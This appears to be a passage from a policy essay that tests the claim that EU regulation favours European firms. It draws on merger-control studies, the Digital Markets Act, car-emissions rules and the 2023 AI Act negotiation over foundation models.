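In *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) tested the charge using the Commission's full record of decisions on mergers notified between 1990 and 2014, over 5,000 in total. They coded details of each deal by hand and added data from about six other sources. Earlier studies had relied on a few hundred deals at most.

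They mainly compared takeovers of EU companies by non-EU buyers, where critics most suspected bias, with all other deals of similar value. They ran dozens of regressions, which compare deals while holding other characteristics constant, and varied the definitions and controls. As they explained in ProMarket, the Commission challenged non-EU takeovers of EU companies at the same rate as other deals or slightly less often. No version of the test showed that the Commission intervened more against American or other non-EU buyers of European companies.

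General Electric and Honeywell were both American, so their deal belongs to the comparison group in that test. But Bradford and colleagues also found that the Commission was, if anything, less likely to challenge foreign buyers as a whole.

A lower rate of challenge could have causes other than leniency. A foreign buyer may have little business in Europe, so its takeover would remove less competition than a merger between two European rivals. Comparing deals of equal value does not correct for this, so the result depends on how well the other controls capture the overlap between the two companies. Some foreign buyers may also have decided against making an offer because they expected a challenge, and those deals are missing from the data.

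### Bias in the cases that matter most

An average over thousands of mergers could also hide bias in the few that threaten a European competitor. Suppose the Commission normally challenges 7.5% of foreign takeovers but challenges 15% of those that would hurt a European competitor. If 50 in every 1,000 foreign takeovers would do so, the overall rate rises only to about 7.9%.

Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2007), in *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?*, used share prices to look for this bias. If a rival's shares fall when two companies announce a merger, investors probably expect the merged company to compete harder, which should benefit consumers and give a regulator less reason to object. Yet in 290 merger proposals from 1990 to 2000, the Commission was more likely to act against a foreign buyer when the shares of European rivals had fallen, which is consistent with protecting local firms.

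The 2011 paper added 184 proposals from 2001 to 2007 and no longer found the pattern. Aktas and colleagues dated the change to around 2002, when an EU court annulled three of the Commission's merger bans and criticised its economic analysis. Reforms in 2004 created a chief economist's office and internal panels to challenge each team's arguments. Both samples include only publicly listed companies, and 184 deals may be too few to detect a weaker bias. The two lines of research are compatible, because the Commission may have protected European rivals in some cases in the 1990s without treating foreign buyers more harshly in general.

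The merger study covers mergers only up to 2014, and European politics has changed since then. *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) repeated that study's result but warned that some member states wanted to use merger review as industrial policy. Their demands grew after 2019, when the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France. Within weeks, the German and French governments published a joint manifesto calling for European champions.

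The merger record is limited evidence about the AI Act, mainly because it covers how officials enforced a law, not how legislators wrote one. Officials applied a legal test that others had written, had to publish their reasons, and could be overturned in court. Ministers and members of the European Parliament choose the test, and they answer to voters who work for local firms. The Commission could therefore enforce a law impartially even if its terms favoured European firms.

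Bradford and colleagues were cautious about extending their result even to other kinds of competition enforcement, because nobody knows how many abuses by dominant companies the Commission chose not to pursue. But they also argued that if the Commission were protectionist, this would be clearest in merger cases, where large companies and visible job losses are at stake.

### The Digital Markets Act

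The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, is a closer comparison because EU lawmakers wrote its terms. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. For example, a gatekeeper may not favour its own products in its rankings and must let users move their data elsewhere.

The European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* lists seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services. The headquarters in the table show how few of them are European.

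| Gatekeeper | Headquarters | Designated services |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | California | 8 |
| Meta | California | 5 |
| Apple | California | 4 |
| Amazon | Washington state | 2 |
| Microsoft | Washington state | 2 |
| Booking | Amsterdam; parent company in Connecticut | 1 |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Beijing | 1 |

Booking.com began in the Netherlands and still has its head office there, but its parent company is American. If Booking.com is counted as American because of its parent, as Google DeepMind was above, American companies own 22 of the 23 services and no EU company owns any.

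The law does not mention nationality. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets size thresholds. According to Verdict, the company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a high enough market value. Computing's *EU names Meta, Apple, Microsoft and others as 'gatekeepers'* puts that value at €75 billion and adds that the service must have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The service must also have at least 10,000 business users a year there.

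These numbers explain much of the list, because few European technology companies are nearly that large. The list also depends on which tests lawmakers chose. The Digital Services Act, a related EU law on illegal content, counts users but not revenue or business customers, and its list of very large platforms includes the German fashion retailer Zalando. The German software company SAP has been worth far more than €75 billion, but it mainly sells software to businesses and does not run a marketplace or social network for the public. Lawmakers could have regulated dominant business software as well, but they chose kinds of service in which American companies lead.

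Officials also have discretion. The size tests create only a presumption that a company is a gatekeeper, and the underlying question is whether it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway and holds a lasting position, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *The European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*. In 2023 the Commission used this discretion to leave out Samsung's web browser, but it also left out Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com.

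In June 2026 the Commission used the same discretion to conclude provisionally that the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers, even though they miss the size tests for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). But the two are the largest cloud providers in the EU, so officials looking only for market power would probably have started with them too.

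### Targeting and incidence

A rule targets foreign firms if lawmakers chose its terms because the firms were foreign. If they would have chosen the same terms for European firms in the same position, the rule is neutral in purpose and burdens foreign firms only because they lead the market. Both kinds of rule would produce the same list of gatekeepers, so the nationalities on the list are poor evidence of lawmakers' motives.

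Better evidence comes from what lawmakers said and how they treated European firms close to the law's size thresholds. Andreas Schwab, the German MEP who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should focus on the five largest American companies and perhaps Alibaba of China. He opposed widening it to include a European company just to please President Biden. The Commission had proposed thresholds of €6.5 billion in turnover and €65 billion in market value, Parliament voted for €8 billion and €80 billion, and the final figures fell between them.

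Schwab clearly had particular American companies in mind. But he described them as the biggest problems for competition, and adding a smaller European company for balance would also have meant choosing by nationality. His remarks show that he knew which companies the law would affect, but not that he would have exempted a European company as large as Google.

*Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* (Auer, 2025) presented the critics' case to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Auer directs competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre. He called EU digital rules "protectionist in effect, if not in express intent" and said Europe's lack of a technology sector was perhaps the main cause of what he saw as its increasingly harmful regulation. His argument is close to the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, applied to technology in general.

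Auer's explanation is that European politicians risk little politically by regulating American companies. Apple employs about 22,000 people in Europe and Meta about 19,000, too few to decide elections or block roads as farmers do. Fines also go into the EU budget and reduce what member states must contribute. Auer contrasts the applause for fines on American firms with the anger when the Commission blocked the merger of Siemens and Alstom. But the decision to block it fits his explanation poorly, because it suggests that officials do not always give way when European governments defend their own companies.

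Lee-Makiyama and Lozano of ECIPE make a stronger claim, that EU planners want to slow foreign rivals. The laws' effects alone cannot establish that motive. Auer's account does not depend on such a motive, since politicians who avoid upsetting local employers would produce much the same laws.

As described above, Bradford answers such critics by arguing that EU action against large American companies has often helped smaller American ones. The DMA partly fits this argument, since Epic Games, a video-game company from North Carolina, has used it to open its own app store on iPhones in the EU. But Spotify, which is Swedish, also gains from limits on Apple, so who benefits from the DMA does not establish its purpose either.

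All the penalties so far have been imposed on American companies. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* lists fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google, or €1.59 billion in total. This pattern is not surprising, because American companies run nearly all the designated services. The fines are also far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. Apple's was less than 0.2%.

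The US government nevertheless regards the fines as discriminatory. In July 2026 President Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices and accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026).

### Cars, where the industry was European

If having a large domestic industry softens EU rules, the effect should appear in the rules for cars. Auer cites a Commission estimate that the sector supports 13.8 million jobs, or 6.1% of EU employment. That figure includes indirect jobs, unlike his counts for Apple and Meta, but 2.6 million people work in vehicle manufacturing alone.

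By 2014 the EU limited nitrogen oxides from new diesel car models to 80 milligrams per kilometre, about twice the American limit. The gap was much wider on the road. Cars had to meet the European limit only in a laboratory, and manufacturers could choose which member state's authority approved a model. In 2011 the Commission's own research centre reported that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides in normal driving than in the test. The EU began work on a road test but had none in force when the Volkswagen scandal broke.

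American regulators, including California's, exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in September 2015. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Most of the cars were in Europe.

The following month, representatives of the member states agreed to require road tests but let new models emit 2.1 times the legal limit, or 168 milligrams, from 2017 and 1.5 times the limit from 2020. The Commission had proposed smaller margins. Uncertainty in portable measuring equipment justified some allowance, but manufacturers had also told the governments they needed more time. Even after such a large scandal, governments with a large car industry were lenient towards it.

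A 2013 dispute over carbon dioxide from cars gives clearer evidence of a host government's influence. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had agreed to limit average emissions from new cars to 95 grams per kilometre from 2020. Germany, whose manufacturers sell many large cars, gathered enough allies to reopen the deal and won a slower start and more generous counting of electric cars. The 95-gram limit survived, but a large domestic industry had delayed and weakened the law.

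The EU also became stricter in some ways after 2015. A 2018 law let the Commission check cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW, two of Germany's largest employers, €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. The money went into the EU budget, as fines on Google do.

American manufacturers sold few diesel cars, which may have made it politically easier for the United States to be strict about diesel. But the United States also enforced its rules against an American company. Cummins, an engine maker from Indiana, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over similar allegations, the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. In Europe, car owners as well as manufacturers had an interest in lenient rules. About half of the new cars sold in the EU in 2015 were diesels,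 and their owners did not want to lose the use of them.

### From platforms and cars to frontier models

The merger record is most useful for predicting how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, since the Commission both reviews mergers and supervises general-purpose AI models. The record gives little reason to expect the Commission to treat OpenAI more harshly than Mistral for the same breach. It cannot explain why the Act contains duties for general-purpose models.

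The DMA is more relevant to that question because the same institutions negotiated it shortly before the AI Act, and it also uses numerical thresholds that few European companies could reach. But a company becomes a gatekeeper under the DMA only after gaining a strong market position, whereas a well-funded start-up could cross the AI Act's computing threshold before it had many customers. A young European AI developer therefore had more reason to fear the AI Act than a young European platform had to fear the DMA.

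The car industry is the best evidence for the claim that local companies weaken and delay laws. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in AI, because a start-up with a few dozen employees could win ministers' support only as a possible national champion. Germany's intervention in 2013 shows that one government can reopen an EU law late in the negotiations if it finds allies. France, Germany and Italy tried something similar over foundation models in 2023.

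## The 2023 negotiation over foundation models in the EU

In November 2023, less than three weeks before the last scheduled round of talks, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove binding duties on foundation models from the AI Act. French and German officials said publicly that they were worried about companies at home. With the support of one more government, the three countries could have blocked the whole law. But a few months later, all the member states approved a text that still contained binding duties for these models, backed by fines.

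### From no duties to duties for every foundation model

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and placed no duties on general-purpose models as such. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, France made an early attempt to add such duties in May 2022, when it held the Council's rotating presidency. It proposed rules for foundation models regardless of their use, including requirements for their training data. A presidency drafts compromises for all the member states, so the text may not have been what France wanted. But before Mistral existed, French officials were willing to propose the kind of rule they fought 18 months later.

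The Council settled its position in December 2022, according to National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). Under that position, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI, but the Commission would decide the details later. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the delay to pressure from large American companies, which wanted the obligations to fall on the firms that use their models.

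ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In March 2023 the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, proposed to treat any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs registered 67 meetings about AI that month, the most in any month of 2023 that Corporate Europe Observatory counted. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of them, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. Microsoft told the Commission that the law should address the risks of applications and not regulate the technology itself.

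Parliament then dropped the high-risk label and wrote a separate, lighter list of duties for foundation models. The change may have resulted from American lobbying or from the doubts of conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss of Germany, who thought the label would cover many harmless activities. Mistral can't have had much influence on it, because the company was only founded that April.

On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its version of the law by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. A new Article 28b in that version covered foundation models of every size. Developers would have to show that they had addressed foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material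 used in training.

### Two start-ups with friends in government

Mistral's founders had worked at Google and Meta. They raised €105 million four weeks after starting the company, when it had fewer than 20 employees. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's minister for the digital economy until 2022, was an adviser and part-owner. At the end of June O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives, many from large European companies, attacked Parliament's text. They complained of "disproportionate compliance costs" for developers and predicted that Europe would fall behind the United States in productivity. In October O warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral.

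He had taken a different position in office, telling a technology conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former colleagues or hold shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

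The two statements are less contradictory than the group implies, because O was speaking about AI law in general in 2022, before ChatGPT, and objected to one part of it in 2023. There is stronger evidence for his connections than for his change of mind. TIME also reports that he was an owner of Mistral and served with its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, on a committee advising the French government on generative AI. *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), a Fortune article, describes him as a close ally of Macron who led Mistral's lobbying.

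Germany's counterpart was Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company met ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August. TIME reported that the state of Baden-Württemberg already used Aleph Alpha's software in its administration and that the federal digital minister hoped to follow "as quickly as possible". It also reported that the economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared at the press conference where the company announced $500 million in funding.

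Ministers' public statements are stronger evidence than a list of meetings, since officials can meet a company often without doing what it asks. At Aleph Alpha's press conference, Habeck argued, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." At another event, he said the company might struggle with rules that a very large firm could manage. French finance minister Bruno Le Maire said that "before regulating, we must innovate", and gave Mistral as an example of a promising company. After a joint cabinet meeting in October, Scholz said that Germany and France did not want to affect the development of models in Europe.

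A German spokesperson in Brussels told TIME that regulating foundation models too much and too early would hinder innovation, particularly for the companies developing them. France's spokesperson said more generally that the country had always defended proportionate rules. But the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that both countries were arguing that regulation would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral.

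Other writers broadly agree with this account. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a "sudden U-turn" by the governments under pressure from national AI companies. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), by a scholar of AI policy on Verfassungsblog, says much the same, but it is only partly independent evidence because it cites earlier work on lobbying by Corporate Europe Observatory. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, also links France's position to the wish for European champions, but attributes Germany's to a more cautious concern for legal clarity and proportionality. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Habeck's remarks about Aleph Alpha.

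The lobbying may not have changed the governments' minds. In April 2023, officials in Germany's economy ministry were already recommending in an internal memo that the ministry make itself "visible" in AI, and in June Macron announced €500 million for AI "champions". Ministers who wanted a champion might have resisted Parliament's text even without lobbying from Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The home-jurisdiction hypothesis requires officials to care about a local developer, whether or not the developer persuaded them.

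### The same argument from American companies

The two start-ups were repeating an earlier argument. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine or a programming language. He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C language, even though people can use it to write malware. Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March, and OpenAI had made it just before releasing ChatGPT.

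The main reply was that fixing a fault once in the model is cheaper than fixing it in a thousand products built on it. Philipp Hacker, a professor of law and technology at the European University Viadrina in Germany, used this argument to defend duties on developers. Dropping those duties would have moved the work to the companies that buy access to models, most of which are far smaller than Google.

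Many European companies were such buyers, yet much of European industry sided with the developers. *Joint statement* (2023), published on 23 November by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, said that only 8% of European companies used AI and that the EU had barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", private start-ups worth over $1 billion. The creative industries took the other side because they wanted to know which works developers had used in training. A government that considered only local business interests would therefore have had reasons both to support and to oppose the duties.

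### From the October tiers to the November breakdown

Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated for the member states. Before a trilogue on 24 October, it circulated a plan with three tiers. All foundation models would have transparency duties, and "very capable" ones, identified by the FLOP used to train them, would have more. The third tier, general-purpose systems in wide use, would be defined by the number of business or private users.

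Aleph Alpha and two smaller companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, joined the European AI Forum, a trade body for European AI companies, in rejecting the FLOP test. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), published on the day of the trilogue, they argued that computing power does not measure risk and that any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. They accepted compulsory documentation and internal adversarial testing for every model, and proposed that other duties depend on a model's openness. Developers that published a model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Closed models would need regular testing by approved outsiders before release and independent audits afterwards.

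This proposal was tougher on closed models than the law the EU eventually passed. It also called for more regulation than Andrulis said he wanted, since he told an audience that October that "foundational technology" needed none. It would have suited a European company that published its models, but it would have hurt OpenAI, which did not publish its best ones. It is the clearest case in the negotiation of European companies asking for rules that would fall more heavily on their American rivals.

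Google (2023) also objected to the tiers, warning governments in an October paper that thresholds based on size, computing power or user numbers would "fail to identify risk and create loopholes". In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the tiered plan, Microsoft instead asked the member states to regulate only the most capable foundation models.

French, German and Italian ministers met in Rome at the end of October to agree a common approach to AI. At a technical meeting on the law on 10 November (9 November according to Taylor Wessing), large member states asked for the rules on foundation models to be withdrawn altogether, and Parliament's team walked out two hours early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP that when he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 10% at most, but a few days later he thought they were about even.

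### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany followed with their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November. The three governments supported the law as a whole but said that the risks of general-purpose AI come from its applications. For foundation models, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory element would be a model card, a document with details such as a model's number of parameters, intended use, limits, bias studies and security tests.

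The governments explicitly opposed having two tiers of foundation models. Under their proposal, no sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could consider penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment. The governments' stated reason was that rules should let "European players" emerge and compete in a global race.

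The agreement nearly stopped the talks, although Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that it was expected to speed them up. An unnamed parliamentary official called the agreement "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss, who had doubted Parliament's first draft, also rejected the three countries' paper. He said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, and that this was what Parliament was asking for.

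On 19 November the Commission tried to rescue the talks by proposing that only a non-binding code apply to the most powerful models. Agence Europe's *European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock on foundation models* reports that by 27 November Parliament was willing, as a fallback, to accept a code of conduct if all developers also had some basic duties and models with systemic risk faced binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

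### Could three governments block the law?

In 2023 Germany had about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. Their combined 47% was more than enough for a blocking minority, but under the EU treaties such a minority must also include at least four states. The other 24 governments could therefore, in theory, have outvoted them with only 53% of the population.

But any fourth state would have completed the blocking minority, even Malta, which has about 0.1% of the EU's population. That state could have abstained, which has the same effect as voting against the law in this kind of vote. With Italy's support, France and Germany needed one more ally instead of two. Without Italy, they would have held about 34% of the population and needed two more states with a little over 1% between them.

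Finding one small ally among 24 governments does not seem difficult. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a news report of 21 November, treated it as foreseeable that statutory rules for foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council. Governments also prefer consensus, and a presidency would have been reluctant to have the EU's three largest economies outvoted even if the treaty allowed it.

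The threat was seriously limited because a blocking minority can stop a law but cannot delete one chapter and pass the rest without Parliament's agreement. The three governments wanted most of the AI Act, as they had said in their paper. By holding out, they would have risked losing all of it, because elections in June 2024 would bring a new Parliament and a new Commission. Parliament faced the same risk, so although each side could threaten to let the law fail, neither wanted it to.

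### The December deal, duty by duty

The last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December and took about 36 hours of talks. The table compares the main duties in Parliament's June text, the three governments' paper and the adopted law.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of the model | All foundation models | Model card for all foundation models | All GPAI models, with an exemption for smaller open-source ones |
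| Information for companies that build on the model | All foundation models | Through the model card | All GPAI models, with the same exemption |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Code of conduct | Systemic-risk tier only |
| Testing | All foundation models, with independent experts | Security tests described in the model card | Systemic-risk tier only; outside experts not compulsory |
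| Cybersecurity | All foundation models | Code of conduct | Systemic-risk tier only |
| Copyright | Summary of copyrighted training data for generative models | Nothing specific | Copyright policy and training summary for all GPAI models |
| Energy use | All foundation models | Nothing specific | Part of the documentation |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Yes |

The governments lost on the principles. They had opposed a second tier, binding rules beyond the model card, and immediate provision for sanctions, and the law includes all three. The law is close to Parliament's fallback position of 27 November. The governments did get a role for codes of practice. Developers can use an approved code to show that they comply with their duties, but those duties are set by law.

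The three governments did much better on who bears the heavier duties. Parliament wanted every developer to assess risks, test its models and secure them. The final law imposes those duties only on the top tier. Developers below it have duties similar to the governments' model card, plus copyright rules and possible fines. In December 2023, Mistral therefore faced duties much closer to what the three governments had asked for, while OpenAI faced duties closer to Parliament's proposal.

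Two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) called the minimum standards "extremely toothless" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. Corporate Europe Observatory went further and said that the start-ups and the large American companies had "captured" the process. Part of its evidence is that Mensch told Le Monde the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us" and Andrulis called it "fine". These remarks suggest that the law no longer worried the two founders, but companies with customers and investors to reassure would be very unlikely to say otherwise. The charge of capture also fails to account for the binding top tier, which neither founder's company had wanted.

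Parliament's text had applied to open foundation models as well as closed ones. The open-source exemption may have been the most valuable gain for Mistral, which had released its first model openly in September. But the exemption was at least as useful to Meta, the best-known publisher of open models, if regulators accepted its licence as open.

Nobody has published a full account of why the Council accepted binding duties in the last days. One plausible explanation is that it did so in exchange for concessions on policing and national security. The governments wanted broad freedom for police to use facial recognition and an exemption for national security, and Parliament resisted both. Tudorache had said in November that the disputes were "interlinked" and that negotiators would have to settle them together. According to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*,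 the law-enforcement chapter was still in strong dispute late in the final session, and France led the demand for the security exemption. If France gave way on models to win on security, it might have chosen differently with a larger AI industry of its own.

### Macron's complaint and the final vote

On 11 December, three days after the deal, Macron said in Toulouse that the new rules were "not a good idea". He said Europe was already "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and risked regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He noted that British companies would not face the same restrictions, and suggested reopening the rules if Europe lost its pioneers because of them. Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* also reports that the French press saw the speech partly as an attack on Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible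 for the law, with whom Macron often disagreed. Breton had called the deal "historic", so two leading French politicians disagreed about a law affecting the same French company.

The speech suggests that France had not got what it wanted. The speech may also have been an attempt to improve the terms, since the governments had yet to vote and officials were still drafting the detailed text. France did not carry out the threat. The 27 governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, Parliament passed it on 13 March, and ministers gave the Council's final approval on 21 May.

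### Why 10^25?

If negotiators had wanted to exempt European developers without naming them, a high computing threshold would have been a good way to do it, because no European model was known to come close to 10^25 FLOP in December 2023.

Few American models exceeded the threshold either. Hacker thought that only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" did. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in early 2024 that GPT-4 was the only one. In October, when negotiators were still discussing a top tier of "very capable" models without an agreed number, a report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, had expected the tier to cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The October estimate used a different definition from the later ones, but the tier does seem to have shrunk by December, and American companies benefited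 from that.

Hacker wanted a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which he thought would have added GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. A rough calculation suggests that it would still have spared Mistral. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. Mistral's first model had about 7.3 billion parameters, and the company did not disclose the number of tokens. Even with a generous guess of 10 trillion, the total would be

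6 × (7.3 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is less than half of Hacker's threshold and about a twentieth of the one in the law. The choice of 10^25 over 10^24 therefore made no immediate difference to the model Mistral had released, but it exempted several American models.

The higher threshold mattered to Mistral because of the models it might train later. If a company multiplies its training compute by four each year, a threshold ten times higher gives it about 20 more months before the stricter duties apply. A minister thinking about a national champion would care about those months, particularly as Mistral did later train models above the threshold.

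The official explanation does not mention Europe's companies. At a briefing after the deal, Commission officials said they had aimed to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They also said lawmakers had not discussed whether the threshold would apply to particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini. The two statements are somewhat inconsistent, because it is hard to target the current frontier without considering the models on it. In later guidance, the Commission again said the threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models, which it said came from "a handful of companies".

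The computing-power test also had other origins. In June 2023, when Mistral was two months old, the European Parliament already wanted a new AI Office to set thresholds for "a large training run" so that it could track them. In October, President Biden, who had no reason to protect a European start-up, issued an executive order on AI that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Aleph Alpha and Google had argued against any such test.

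No document or statement from the talks shows that negotiators picked 10^25 to spare European firms. They may have done so, since trilogues are secret and an official would be unlikely to admit it. But a wish to regulate the two or three most capable models of the time, which happened to be American, would also explain the number. The Commission can also place models below the threshold in the top tier, so European firms were never guaranteed an exemption, which makes deliberate protection a little less likely.

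The rules may have threatened small developers less than O's warning suggested. Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society that complying with stricter rules would add about 1% to the cost of developing a model in the 10^24 FLOP range. If Mistral had spent its entire first €105 million on such models, compliance would have cost about €1 million. The Future Society wanted the stricter rules, and its estimate leaves out the time compliance would take from Mistral's staff of 20. Still, the estimate would have to be many times too low for the rules to put a company with that much money out of business.

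### Microsoft and the question of whose lobbying it was

In February 2024, after the ambassadors' vote, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models on its cloud service. Critics had heard for months that Europe needed a "sovereign" AI industry, but its main candidate was now working with OpenAI's largest backer. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

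Nothing made public so far shows that it did. The investment was about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first month, and Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved in the talks said Microsoft and Google had eased off their lobbying towards the end because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. This could happen without any agreement between the companies, since those with the same interest can leave the lobbying to whichever has the best chance of succeeding, much as Olson's theory predicts.

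Critics tried to discredit Mistral's lobbying by suggesting that it served Microsoft. Their explanation depends on the same local advantage that the home-jurisdiction hypothesis proposes. Microsoft already had offices in Brussels, a large budget and easy access to commissioners, so it would have needed a start-up with 20 employees only if French ministers were more willing to listen to a French company.

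The developers' requests give the hypothesis less support, because European developers did not clearly win anything that American ones sought and failed to get. Google and Aleph Alpha both opposed a computing threshold, but the law includes one. It limits stricter duties to the most capable models, which is close to what Microsoft had requested. Google, Microsoft and Meta had all objected to disclosing copyrighted training data, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch worried about trade secrets, but the law requires every developer to publish a summary of its training data.

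American companies had spent years telling European officials to regulate uses instead of models. The Council still kept some duties for general-purpose AI in its 2022 text, although it put off the details. France and Germany demanded the removal of binding rules only after each had a developer of its own to promote. The timing cannot prove that Mistral and Aleph Alpha caused this demand, because ChatGPT made the technology look far more valuable in the same period. But together with what the ministers said, the timing makes the two companies the most likely cause.

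### Two governments with developers and one without

Mistral's role rules out the simplest form of the home-jurisdiction hypothesis, in which the EU regulated frontier developers because it had none to protect. The EU had at least one company that ministers hoped would become a frontier developer, and they protected it even though this did them some political harm. This supports the more modest claim that governments defend local developers, and fits the idea that a national champion can matter long before it employs many people.

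Opposition from France, Germany and Italy narrowed the stricter duties but did not remove them. A supporter of the strongest version of the home-jurisdiction explanation could reply that Mistral was too small, and that if the EU had had five companies of OpenAI's size, the three governments would have found the fourth state they needed to block the duties. The negotiation cannot refute that, but it does show that the EU adopted binding duties over the objections of its three largest members, two of which had a developer they wanted to promote.

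Italy is harder to explain because it had no company comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. The simplest prediction is that it would have sided with Parliament or stayed out of the dispute. When TIME asked the three governments for their reasons, Italy's representatives did not reply in time. Its ministers may have hoped Italy would produce a leading AI company of its own, wanted to help Italian manufacturers use AI cheaply, or sought French and German support on another issue. Without a record of their reasons, none of these possibilities is evidence for the hypothesis.

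Spain, like Italy, had no prominent developer of foundation models, yet its government spent the autumn promoting the tiers that Italy opposed, although as president of the Council it was partly acting for others. The two member states that did have such a developer both signed the joint paper, and Italy was the only one of the other 25 to sign. This favours the hypothesis, but the signatories were also the EU's three largest economies, which often draft joint positions on industrial policy. With so few cases, economic size explains who signed as well as the location of developers does, and it also accounts for Italy.

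## California's veto of SB 1047 and its signing of SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI developers, by wide margins in 2024. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law aimed at the same companies. If hosting frontier developers makes a government lenient, California should have been one of the hardest places in the world to pass a law regulating them. The developers were in California throughout, so their location cannot by itself explain all three decisions.

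### The votes in the legislature

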